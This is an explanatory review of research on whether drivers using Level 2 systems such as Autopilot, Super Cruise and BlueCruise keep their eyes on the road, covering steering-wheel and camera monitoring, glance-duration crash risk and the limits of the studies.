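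Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. They may not have understood the message, or they may have hoped Autopilot would switch on anyway. In eight of the nine lockout clips in which hands were visible, a hand was already on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so some of these drivers may have believed they were complying. That doesn't excuse ignoring a continuous tone, but it makes the lockouts weaker evidence of deliberate misuse.

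### Better conduct, or better timing?

Drivers let fewer reminders escalate and lockouts became rare, which on an optimistic reading means that reminders work. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, calls escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", according to IIHS, but says better safeguards are needed to turn that change into more attentive driving.

The other reading is that drivers learned how long they could ignore the system before it became annoying. IIHS's president, David Harkey, argues that if a car trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. Pnina Gershon of MIT, who worked on the trial, calls such responses "check behaviors", brief touches or glances that satisfy the monitor without fully restoring attention (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, *NTSB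 Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology*, 2026). Cooper and colleagues saw similar behavior in Utah, where some drivers treated warnings as a nuisance and silenced them with gentle pressure on the wheel.

The second reading better fits what drivers did with their hands. They set off more first-stage reminders and let go of the wheel sooner afterwards. If they had learned to hold the wheel, they would have set off fewer. The fall in escalations fits both readings, because a driver who wants to keep using a phone also has good reason to nudge the wheel before the tone sounds.

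It is less clear that drivers learned how long they could look away. A person who watches the road with both hands in their lap gets the same reminders as one reading a message. The extra looks at the lap and the extra secondary tasks suggest that some drivers used the time for other things, but total time looking at the road barely changed. The trial also included no drivers who used Autopilot without reminders, and it did not measure the same people driving manually. In Utah, phone use rose over the weeks with or without automation, so some of the rise in the Tesla trial might have happened in any new car.

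The Volvo results fit the idea that steering-wheel reminders mainly affect whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel. In the last two weeks, drivers in group C, which had the more insistent warnings, took their hands off for about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds in group A. Yet they spent far more time than group A on visual-manual tasks. The groups differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove anything about the warnings.

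Mueller and colleagues propose testing reminders that start earlier and escalate faster, perhaps adapting to how often a driver has already needed them. According to IIHS (2024), many systems' reminders come too late or are too mild to rouse a driver whose mind is wandering. Earlier reminders would leave drivers less time to drift off between them. But if the car relies on a torque sensor, they might only teach drivers to nudge the wheel more often, which they can do while reading a phone. The car needs a camera that tracks drivers' eyes to respond to where they are looking.

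## Do hands-free systems with driver-facing cameras keep eyes on the road?

People driving hands-free while a camera monitors them mostly watch the road. In an MIT trial, they were looking at it 83% of the time just before the system stopped steering. In a German project, they looked at it at least as much as people whose cars required hands on the wheel. Neither project varied only the camera, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the camera. Tesla now also relies mainly on a camera to monitor drivers, but the glance studies of its cars date from before that change.

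### From a face to a warning

Hands-free systems are still Level 2, so the driver must supervise them as closely as any other Level 2 system. Since drivers may take both hands off the wheel on approved roads, the car can no longer check on them by measuring torque on the wheel. *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a research report by the Aachen engineering company fka, describes the usual replacement, a small camera that faces the driver from the steering column, the instrument panel, the central display or beside the rear-view mirror, with infrared lights for the dark. Software estimates where the driver's head or eyes are pointing and measures how long they point away from the road. If that time passes a limit, the car gives a warning.

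Gershon, Mehler and Reimer report in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* that General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped, limited-access highways, monitors drivers by the direction of their head. A driver who moves mainly their eyes, a "lizard" in the earlier MIT work, might therefore look at a screen without setting off a warning. Ford says that BlueCruise checks both gaze and head position, even through sunglasses, and detects when something blocks the camera. Tesla says its cabin camera doesn't need a full view of the eyes. When the eyes are hidden, software presumably has to rely on the head, which is a less accurate guide to where the driver is looking.

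### How many seconds?

The companies describe only loosely when their warnings begin. Ford's begin when a driver has "lingered a little too long" with their eyes off the road. Tesla's begin when a driver "repeatedly looks away", and its manual gives no number of seconds. Super Cruise's alerts, which a driver can see, hear and feel, start once apparent inattention passes a threshold.

fka gives exact times for the cars in its own road trial near Munich, without naming the makers. Four of them were hands-on cars that checked only for hands on the wheel. The other two were hands-free prototypes with cameras.

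| Test cars | First warning | Second warning | Demand to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hands-on cars | 15 s without hands on the wheel | 20 s | 25 s |
| Hands-free prototype 1 | 3–5 s with eyes off the road, depending on speed | 7–9 s | 10–12 s |
| Hands-free prototype 2 | 5 s with eyes off the road | 8 s | 13 s |

In the prototypes, a driver could respond to the first warning by looking at the road, but the second warning also required taking the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the car slowed down or came to a controlled stop.

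These cameras reacted much sooner than the hands-on systems, but five seconds is still a long time to look away, enough for a car at 65 mph to cover about 475 feet. Most long glances, which researchers define as those over 2 seconds, would also end before the first warning. Tesla owners' looks at the screen and lap fit a log-normal curve with a mean of 1.54 seconds and a log-scale spread of 0.5. On that curve, 22% of looks last more than 2 seconds, about 6% more than 3 seconds, and only about 0.5% more than 5 seconds. A 5-second limit would therefore catch roughly one long glance in fifty, and a 3-second limit about one in four. Very long looks may be more common than the curve predicts, but a camera with limits like these can shorten ordinary two- and three-second looks only indirectly, by making drivers more careful.

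Warning drivers earlier does not necessarily help. fka's literature review describes a 2015 experiment that compared warnings after 2 and 7 seconds of looking away. With the 2-second limit, participants got used to the prompts and started to ignore them. In fka's own driving simulator study, drivers did not respond better with a 3-second limit than with a 5-second one.

### Four seconds at the phone, half a second at the road

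After investigating two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB found another weakness in limiting single glances. In Ford's system, brief glances at the road reset the timer.

If the limit is 5 seconds and any look at the road restarts the count, a driver who repeatedly reads a phone for 4 seconds and looks up for half a second will never get a warning, despite looking away 89% of the time. Software that also added up the time spent looking away over the previous 20 seconds would count nearly 18 seconds and could warn the driver.

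A brief look at the road can silence a camera-based reminder, much as nudging the wheel silences a steering-based one. The NTSB has recommended that Ford's new cars also warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over a longer period. It also wants the software to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of it, since the driver's head and eyes point in almost the same direction either way.

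### Fourteen drivers in a Cadillac

The most detailed glance data from a hands-free car on public roads come from the MIT study. *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) examined what happens when Super Cruise, rather than the driver, ends the automated steering.

In MIT's field trial, fourteen people from the Boston area each borrowed a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. They drove 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the system disengaged itself 265 times, about once every 21 miles. The causes included system failures, entry into construction zones, and drivers accelerating beyond what the cruise control could manage. One driver had 52 of these disengagements, and at least one had none.

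Annotators labelled the driver's eyes and hands in every frame from 10 seconds before each disengagement to 10 seconds after it. The analysis covers the 187 disengagements in which both were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least 10 seconds. The table combines figures from the published paper with fuller ones from the conference version.

| | 10 s before | 10 s after |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of glances to the road | 0.91 | 0.69 |
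| Median share of glances to the instrument cluster | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Moves from one glance area to another, all events | 845 | 1,218 |
| Mean glance at the instrument cluster | 0.71 s | 0.84 s |
| Mean glance down or at the centre stack | 1.34 s | 0.89 s |
| Glance at the road, 85th percentile | 6.63 s | 1.77 s |

The instrument cluster is the panel behind the steering wheel, and the category also includes looks at the wheel itself. The figures are better read as shares of time than as shares of glances, the term Gershon and colleagues use, because the conference paper charts where drivers were looking at each moment. The two medians before the disengagement add up to more than 1 because each came from a separate model.

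Drivers had both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time with Super Cruise on. When it disengaged, they took 2.4 seconds to start steering with both hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 57 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds, though Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver steers. Drivers chose when to hold the wheel. If they held it on harder stretches, where they were more alert anyway, having their hands off the wheel accounts for less than the full 0.6 seconds.

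### Looking for an explanation on the display

Hands-free driving had fallen to a low, steady level 1.5 seconds after the disengagement, but drivers took an average of 6.1 seconds to begin returning their gaze to the road. In between, they looked back and forth between the road and the instrument cluster. They glanced off the road more often, though not for significantly longer at a time, and their long, steady looks at the road nearly disappeared.

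Tesla owners who took over by choice did the reverse and looked at the road more afterward. They knew why Autopilot was turning off. The Cadillac drivers had to find out why their system had turned off and whether adaptive cruise control was still on. It stayed on in 89% of the events, and in the other 11% everything turned off. A driver who wrongly assumed it was still on might wait for the car to brake when it was not going to.

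Gershon and colleagues interpret the glances as a search for information about the disengagement or the state of the system. Consistent with this, looks at the lap and centre stack fell from 5% to 2% of the time, so drivers were not carrying on with a phone. Drivers looked at the road 68% of the time in the five seconds after the disengagement, compared with 83% in the five seconds before. They therefore spent about three quarters of a second less looking at the road when they had to steer.

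A message that drivers could understand in one look, or that appeared closer to their line of sight, might reduce this loss. The study couldn't measure by how much, because every driver had the same display. It does show that a takeover warning itself draws drivers' eyes away from the road, much as the silent reminders in the Model 3 trial drew them to the touchscreen.

### Did the camera make the difference?

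Drivers looked at the road 83% of the time in the Cadillac, while Tesla owners did so 64% of the time before taking over from Autopilot. The Tesla owners spent 17% of that time looking at the lap and centre stack, compared with about 5% in the Cadillac. Both studies come from the same MIT group and use similar glance areas. The Cadillac had a camera and the Teslas had a torque sensor, but these figures alone don't show that this caused the difference.

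Many other differences between the Cadillac and Tesla data could each move the off-road share by several points. The Cadillac drivers were screened volunteers in a borrowed car, while the Tesla drivers were owners with settled habits. Super Cruise worked only on mapped highways. The Tesla figure comes from takeovers the driver planned, and the Cadillac figure comes from takeovers the car forced. The cars also had different screens in different places.

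Every driver in the Cadillac study had the camera all the time, and the study compares the seconds before and after a disengagement. To measure the camera's effect, researchers would need to observe the same people in the same car, with the camera's warnings on in some weeks and replaced by torque reminders in other weeks.

### The German carmakers' comparison

The project behind fka's report, number 369 in the German industry's FAT research series, compared hands-free with hands-on driving. The VDA, the German carmakers' association, commissioned the project, and researchers at universities in Aachen and Munich did much of the work. Germany did not allow hands-free Level 2 driving at the time, so carmakers that wanted to sell it there had a clear interest in the results. The project team presented its main findings to a task force on driver assistance in January 2023.

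Some of the evidence is confidential data from VDA members, covering about 320 hours of hands-free driving, 160 hours of hands-on driving and 130 hours of "manual" driving, which here includes adaptive cruise control. Drivers looked at the windscreen slightly more in hands-free use than in the other two conditions, and less at the instrument panel and centre stack. During hands-free use, their glances were similar whether or not their hands were on the wheel.

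Outsiders can't check these results. The confidentiality agreement barred fka from reporting any effect that appeared in only one of the two data sets, so the report would omit results on which the sets disagreed. fka could also compare only totals, so differences in roads, traffic and drivers may explain some of the gap.

In the Munich road trial, thirty people borrowed a hands-on car for about five days and then drove a hands-free prototype. Another thirty drove only the prototype. The researchers compared 45-minute stretches of driving and labelled the video for 19 people in the first group and 26 in the second. Off-road glances of more than 2 seconds were rare and about equally common with both kinds of system. Drivers spent a slightly higher share of the time looking at the road in the prototypes, under a strict definition that counts only the driver's side of the windscreen as road.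 They kept their hands on the wheel about 45% of the time in the prototypes.

The researchers also calculated how many warnings a camera with limits of 5, 8 and 13 seconds would have given the hands-on drivers. The average was as low as in the prototypes, but a few hands-on drivers would have received very many warnings. This suggests that a camera may make little difference for most drivers but a large one for the few who look away for very long periods.

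The trial's design favoured the hands-free prototypes. An experimenter chose the route and rode along on every hands-free drive, while people drove the hands-on cars alone. Few drivers would read a phone for five seconds with a researcher in the car. The hands-free drives were also short, and the drivers were using the system for the first time, so the results don't show drivers' habits after months of use.

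fka acknowledges a further limit, which applies to all its studies including those in simulators. The cars with a camera were always the ones that allowed hands-free driving, so nobody can separate the two effects. If taking the hands off makes people look away more and the camera makes them look away less, the two could cancel out. Earlier studies that fka reviewed point that way, since drivers of hands-free systems without any monitoring looked at the road less. The fair conclusion is that hands-free driving with a camera was no worse for attention than hands-on driving with a wheel sensor, at least over a short, partly supervised trial. A hands-on system with a camera might do better than both.

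### Tesla moves from the wheel to the cabin camera

In 2021, Tesla began using its cabin camera to monitor drivers, in addition to the torque sensor. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension* on the fan site Not Tesla App, said the camera above the mirror could detect an inattentive driver while Autopilot was on. Teslarati reports that when the magazine Consumer Reports tested a 2022 Model S and Model Y, drivers could keep using Autopilot while looking away or using a phone, and even with the camera covered.

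In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA's investigators raised concerns that Autosteer's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

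The larger change came later in 2024, and only for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Version 12.4.1 no longer required drivers to touch the wheel as long as they were looking at the road and the camera could see their eyes clearly, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Goes Out*. A green dot on the screen showed that camera monitoring was active. The release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2* describe the camera as the primary means of checking attention.

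The written rule took longer to change. An April 2025 copy of the manual from Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. By May 2026 the same passage told them to remain attentive and be ready to take over at all times, and an August 2026 edition from Tesla repeats this. The May 2026 manual sets out how the car enforces it:

| What happens | What the car does |
|---|---|
| The driver repeatedly looks away | Shows a warning, which clears when the driver pays attention to the road again |
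| The camera detects a handheld device | Shows a reminder to pay attention |
| The camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms | Shows a periodic message to turn the wheel slightly |
| The driver keeps ignoring warnings | Escalates them, then disables the system for the rest of the drive (a "strikeout") |
| The driver still doesn't steer | Sounds a continuous chime, turns on the hazard lights and stops |
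| The car accumulates five strikeouts | Suspends Autosteer and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for a week |

A strikeout expires after three and a half days if the driver doesn't get another. In the Model 3 trial, one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and at least five of those came in the first week. Under the present rules, that driver would probably have lost automated steering for a week early in the month.

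The first row describes a large improvement in principle, because the car now responds to where drivers look, but whether it works well in practice is disputed. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA in September 2026 to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, after footage showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The footage shows that some people can sleep in a moving Tesla, but without a count of the drivers who stayed awake, we can't calculate a rate. European regulators had already approved the system using a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), so outside researchers can't use that file to settle the question.

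The glance studies of Tesla drivers by MIT, Virginia Tech and IIHS don't answer the question either, because the cars in them monitored drivers through torque on the steering wheel. The Cadillac results come from 14 people in a 2018 model, and the Munich results come from prototypes. Neither covers BlueCruise, which Ford had put into 1.22 million vehicles by January 2026 (Mixon, 2026, *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*). Ford and Tesla cars already have cameras that track drivers' attention on every hands-free trip. With the drivers' consent, records from those cameras could show how often people look away under the current rules, and whether they look away less often after a warning or only for less time.

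## Do longer looks away make supervised driving more dangerous?

In manual driving, drivers who look away for more than 2 of the 6 seconds around the start of a conflict have about twice the usual odds of a crash or near-crash. This result is the main evidence for the 2-second limit researchers use to define a long glance. Later work on rear-end crashes showed that when drivers look away matters at least as much as how long they look away. Nearly all of this evidence comes from drivers who were steering and braking themselves. Crash records from Level 2 cars show that some drivers fail to react to clearly visible hazards, but the records rarely show where those drivers were looking.

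### Two seconds out of six

For the 100-Car study, Virginia Tech filmed people driving 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) added up how long drivers looked away during the 5 seconds before and 1 second after the start of each conflict, such as when the car ahead braked. It compared these totals with those from 5,000 six-second stretches of ordinary driving. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means the same odds of a crash or near-crash as for a driver who looked ahead throughout. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

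| Total time looking away, out of 6 s | Odds ratio, all looks | Odds ratio, leaving out mirrors and side windows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 (0.91–1.89) | 1.13 (0.67–1.92) |
| 0.5–1.0 s | 0.82 (0.60–1.13) | 1.12 (0.79–1.59) |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 0.92 (0.65–1.31) | 1.14 (0.79–1.65) |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 1.26 (0.89–1.79) | 1.41 (0.98–2.04) |
| More than 2.0 s | 2.19 (1.72–2.78) | 2.27 (1.79–2.86) |

These figures are for total time looking away, so three looks of 0.7 seconds each would put a driver in the bottom row without a single long glance. Most of the events were also near-crashes. Among those that involved a secondary task or drowsiness, for example, there were 240 near-crashes and 39 crashes, and a crash could be any contact at any speed. The figures therefore don't prove that a 2-second glance doubles the risk of a crash, though people often say they do.

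The data also fit a gradual rise in risk, so they don't show that risk jumps at 2 seconds. The bottom row of the table covers everything from 2 to 6 seconds, so it mixes drivers who looked away for just over 2 seconds with some who hardly looked at the road. With mirror checks left out, the odds ratio is already 1.41 between 1.5 and 2 seconds, although this narrowly misses statistical significance.

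Klauer and colleagues estimated that looking away for more than 2 seconds accounted for about 23% of the crashes and near-crashes in which the filmed driver was at fault, or 19% excluding mirror checks. These estimates assume that looking away caused the extra risk. Drivers who look away a lot may also follow too closely or drive when tired, which would make the true share smaller.

### From a finding to a design rule

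In 2013 NHTSA published voluntary guidelines for the screens and controls that carmakers build into cars. The guidelines recommend that no task require a driver to look away for more than 2 seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Releases Guidelines to Minimize Distracted Driving* (2013). Carmakers test a task by measuring people's glances as they perform it. If the task fails, the car should block it during driving, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

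The guidelines draw on the 100-Car work, but they limit the length of single glances, whereas that work totaled the time spent looking away within a 6-second window. The limit is sensible for designers, who can shorten a menu but can't control how often someone opens it. It is less useful for separating safe driving from dangerous driving. The 12-second total was controversial too. In the Federal Register (2013), NHTSA responded to objections that it had not shown longer tasks to be less safe, and to requests for stricter limits.

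That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the driver or the car is steering. But the guidelines rate a task by the looks it requires, and a Level 2 driver may look away for longer than any task requires because the car keeps to its lane.

### A short look at the wrong moment

The next large study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in six US states over about 50 million miles. *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) used these recordings to study crashes and near-crashes with a vehicle ahead. Only 20% to 30% of the data was ready when the researchers requested it, so they had about 45 crashes to study.

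Looking away for more than 2 of the 6 seconds had an odds ratio of 2.1, almost exactly reproducing the earlier result. The odds ratios were much larger when the analysis considered when drivers looked away. For the 2 seconds centred on the moment the car ahead's brake lights came on, looking away throughout had an odds ratio of 9.3 for crashes and 3.7 for near-crashes, compared with not looking away at all. The 9.3 is imprecise because there were so few crashes, but the odds were clearly higher.

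Once Victor and colleagues had accounted for the share of time a driver spent looking away between 3 seconds and 1 second before the crash, the share in earlier 2-second periods added almost nothing to their predictions. The number of looks away also hardly mattered, but the length of the longest look, the average length of a look and the number of looks over 2 seconds did.

In most cases, drivers looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close and looked back too late. Most of the looks that led to crashes lasted less than 2 seconds.

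The danger depends on how fast the gap closes as well as on how long the look lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, 25 metres apart, and the one in front brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, just as the driver behind looks away. If that driver looks away for 1.5 seconds and takes another second to react, the gap shrinks by 22 metres and the cars are closing at nearly 40 mph, so a crash is certain. If the car in front brakes gently instead, at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind can look away for 2.5 seconds, take the same second to react, brake hard and still have about 8 metres left when the gap stops closing.

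One long look away can still be far more dangerous than one short look. Short looks lead to most of the crashes partly because drivers take so many more of them. The number of crashes after each kind of look is the number of those looks multiplied by the average risk of each.

*In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) later used SHRP 2 data to find how long a single look away can last before it becomes much riskier. The odds ratio changed most at 2.7 and 3.7 seconds, and odds ratios were much higher for the longest single look than for the total time looking away. To help set thresholds for driver-monitoring cameras, Han and colleagues calculated that a camera would warn ordinary drivers about once every 11 minutes with a 2.7-second limit and once every 40 minutes with a 3.7-second limit. A 2-second limit would have produced more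 warnings, most of them when nothing was about to happen.

### How much of the look is left?

There is also reason to worry about long looks without relying on crash data. If a hazard appears at a random moment while the driver is looking away, a longer look means, on average, a longer wait before the driver looks back.

A hazard is more likely to fall in a long look than in a short one, simply because a long look takes up more time. If X is the length of a look and E[X] its average, the chance that the hazard falls in a look of length x is proportional to x times how common such looks are. Wherever it falls, on average half of the look is still to come. Averaging x/2 over the looks that hazards fall in gives

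expected time left = E[X²] / (2E[X])

Because of the squared term, long looks add disproportionately to the expected time left. If every look lasts 1 second, the expected time left is 0.5 seconds. If 80% of looks last 0.8 seconds and 20% last 2.5 seconds, then E[X] is 1.14, E[X²] is 1.76, and the expected time left is about 0.77 seconds. The average look is 14% longer, but the driver remains unaware of the hazard for 55% longer on average.

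The last two rows of this table use log-normal curves fitted to Tesla owners' looks at the screen and lap, with Autopilot off and on.

| Looks away | Average look | Expected time left | Hazards that fall in a look over 2 s | Hazards with more than 2 s still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.0 s | 1.00 s | 0.50 s | 0% | 0% |
| All 1.14 s | 1.14 s | 0.57 s | 0% | 0% |
| 80% at 0.8 s, 20% at 2.5 s | 1.14 s | 0.77 s | 44% | 9% |
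| Tesla owners, Autopilot off | 0.95 s | 0.61 s | 11% | 2% |
| Tesla owners, Autopilot on | 1.54 s | 0.99 s | 39% | 11% |

The average is the same in the second and third rows, so most of the difference between them comes from the spread. For the Tesla owners, the expected time left rises by about 0.4 seconds, or 11 metres at 65 mph. The last column changes more. With Autopilot on, a hazard that appears during a look at the screen or lap is about five times as likely to go unseen for at least another 2 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 58 metres (190 feet) in that time, before the driver begins to react.

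The calculation assumes a hazard appears while the driver is looking away. How often that happens depends on the off-road share, which rose from 24% to 36% in the same group of owners. Longer looks and a larger off-road share both increase the risk, so their combined effect is greater than either figure suggests alone.

### Hazards do not arrive at random

Drivers choose when to look away, so if they take their long looks on empty stretches and keep watching when a car ahead seems about to brake, fewer hazards will occur during long looks than the formula predicts. The SHRP 2 drivers did this to some extent, since they seldom looked away when the gap to the car ahead was already closing. Drivers can also look back early, because they may notice brake lights in their peripheral vision or hear a collision warning. And a hazard that was visible before the driver looked away isn't new to them.

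The assumption can also be too optimistic. In a common sequence in the SHRP 2 crashes, the car ahead hid a queue building up in front of it. The driver judged it safe to look away when the danger was already there. Virginia Tech (2006) similarly concluded from the 100-Car study that drivers often can't predict when it is safe to look away, because the situation can change abruptly.

The most relevant evidence comes from Anderson and colleagues' study of 12 Tesla owners in Virginia on roads with junctions. When the owners were steering, they looked away less often before driving straight through a junction, but they did not do this when Autopilot was steering. If that tentative result holds up, drivers using a Level 2 system are less careful about when they look away, and the random-moment formula would describe them better than it describes manual drivers.

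### Does the risk carry over when the car is driving?

A long look away is probably less dangerous with a Level 2 system on. The system keeps the car in its lane and brakes for most slowing traffic of the kind that caused the SHRP 2 crashes. Adaptive cruise control can also keep a longer gap than many drivers would. In *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than 2 seconds behind the car in front when the look began. Drivers also use these systems mostly on highways, and Han and colleagues found lower odds ratios for looking away on controlled-access roads than on others.

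The reasons on the other side concern the conflicts that the system leaves to the driver. In an invented example, a manual driver faces 1,000 conflicts and fails to respond in time to 1% of them, which results in 10 crashes. If a Level 2 system handles 950 of those conflicts, the driver has to handle 50. Missing 5% of the 50 would result in 2.5 crashes, and missing 20% would result in 10, the same as in manual driving. Drivers in this example could therefore become 20 times as likely to miss a conflict before the system's whole benefit was lost.

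That margin may be less comfortable than it sounds, because the remaining 50 conflicts are unlikely to be typical. They are the ones the system couldn't handle, and it may give no warning of them. A system can also create a conflict. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described the car braking from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate for no reason.

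Drivers who look back at the road may still not be ready to take over. When people steer, what they see guides their hands directly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* says that automated steering breaks this link, and cites an experiment in which drivers with automated steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after taking over. Drivers also need time to work out what is happening around them, and *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that a sudden failure may not leave them enough time.

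### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track with 106 drivers in three experiments. Each driver supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers, all from Volvo Cars, concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

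The 28% can't be taken as an estimate for highways, because some drivers on a test track may have expected the car to stop or thought a garbage bag wasn't worth avoiding. But the result shows that half an hour of good performance can be enough to make some people wait for the car to act, and glance data would record all 21 drivers as attentive.

Off-road glances are an incomplete measure of distraction. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström note that drivers sometimes need to look away from the road ahead, and that failing to check a side road or mirror is also a kind of distraction.

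### Near-crashes in the Virginia Tech cars

A more direct approach is to count crashes and near-crashes with the systems on and off. Dunn and colleagues calculated each driver's rate per 1,000 minutes of driving in both groups, owners and newcomers. This rate reflects the combined effect of the system, the driver and the road, so it can't isolate the effect of glances. A driver who looks away more on a quiet highway may still have fewer near-crashes there than when steering through town.

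Near-crashes far outnumber crashes, so they dominate any rate that combines the two. In the SHRP 2 data, looking away at the wrong moment was much more strongly linked to crashes than to near-crashes. If the same is true of Level 2 cars, a combined rate will understate the danger of looking away.

Drivers also sped at different rates with the systems on and off, so the same glance can carry a different risk in the two conditions. A 2-second look covers 58 metres at 65 mph and 67 metres at 75 mph. Dunn and colleagues recorded judgement errors, mostly driving at least 10 mph over the limit, in 17.5% of the owners' clips when both systems were available but off and in 11% when both were on. Among the newcomers, speeding was more common with the systems on.

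### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least 10.

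Ordinary long glances can't explain these crashes. A driver who looked away for 2 seconds just as the hazard came into view would still have had 3 seconds to brake or steer. On the curve for Tesla owners, only about one look in 200 at the screen or lap lasts more than 5 seconds. The crash counts don't show whether the drivers took one of those rare looks, looked away again and again with only brief checks of the road, fell asleep, or were looking straight at the hazard, like the drivers on the Volvo test track.

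The investigation also did not measure how common such failures are. NHTSA started from crashes, so it had no comparable record of drivers who looked away for just as long without crashing. Researchers would need both kinds of record to calculate an odds ratio like the one from the 100-Car study.

Investigations of individual Level 2 crashes have pointed to overreliance on the system, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. But evidence of where the driver was looking is often missing, as it was at Williston. Driver-facing cameras make this evidence easier to find, and after two fatal BlueCruise crashes the NTSB was able to criticise how Ford's system treats repeated short looks.

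NHTSA's later investigations of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) concern what the car does more than where the driver looks. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and another in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. A driver would have to notice such failures within a second or two, often at junctions, so even a glance away from the road of ordinary length could be too long.

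### Insurance claims

Insurers have much larger samples. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on cars with Nissan's and BMW's partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

Drivers' inattention may have cancelled out the benefit of the technology, but the result has other possible explanations. Claims records show which equipment a car has, but usually not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Suppose 10% of an owner's crashes would happen in the conditions in which they use the system. Preventing 30% of those would lower the owner's total by only 3%, and if longer looks away caused 30% more, the total would rise by the same amount. Differences in who buys the better-equipped car could hide either effect.

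## What can these studies not show?

In nearly all the on-road studies, drivers decided for themselves when to use the Level 2 system, so the studies can't show how much of the extra looking away the system caused. Most also followed no more than a few dozen people, in cars whose software has since changed. The cameras recorded only where drivers looked, so what they noticed is unknown.

### Quiet roads and the decision to switch on

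Drivers use these systems selectively. In the Dutch trial, Stapel and colleagues found that people used Level 2 automation for about 60% of their highway time but less than 8% of their time on roads with speed limits below 70 km/h. They preferred to steer for themselves on the links between highways. On highways, they used automation least in congested but moving traffic, at 30 to 80 km/h.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a driver spends half the time on quiet stretches, looking away 20% of the time, and half on busy stretches, looking away 8% of the time, whether the system is on or off. If the driver has it on for 80% of the quiet driving and 30% of the busy driving, they will look away 16.7% of the time with the system on and 10.7% with it off. That six-point gap is nearly as large as the one Dunn and colleagues found among owners in Virginia,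 although they had reduced any such bias by pairing clips with similar speeds and times of day.

Comparing each driver with themselves removes lasting differences between people. For example, people who enjoy new technology may use both their phones and their Level 2 systems more than other people do, and pooling all drivers would then make the system appear to cause their phone habits. But a within-driver comparison doesn't remove differences between one person's quiet and busy moments, so the false gap in the example, which involves only one driver, would remain.

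Many researchers, including Russell and colleagues, therefore take their manual-driving data from periods when the system was available but off. This excludes car parks and side streets, where the system couldn't have been on. But the driver still had some reason for leaving it off, possibly a merge or heavy traffic.

In the Dutch trial, the apparent effect of automation depended on which period of manual driving it was compared with. In the Teslas, the standard deviation of drivers' head direction on highways was 13.5 degrees in the month without automation and 15.7 degrees later, when drivers could have used the automation but chose to steer. The standard deviation during Level 2 driving did not differ significantly from the first figure but was lower than the second. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same recordings that automation had no effect on scanning or that it reduced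 scanning. Stapel and colleagues warn that studies without a period of instructed manual driving risk this kind of mistake.

Instructing drivers to drive manually for comparison has problems too. The manual month always came first in the Dutch trial, so the season and the drivers' familiarity with the car changed along with the automation. Despite the instruction, BMW drivers used some form of automation on 15 trips that month, ten of them by one person, and the researchers had to drop those trips. The comparison was also uneven because drivers still chose where to use automation in the later months, while the manual month included the busy stretches as well.

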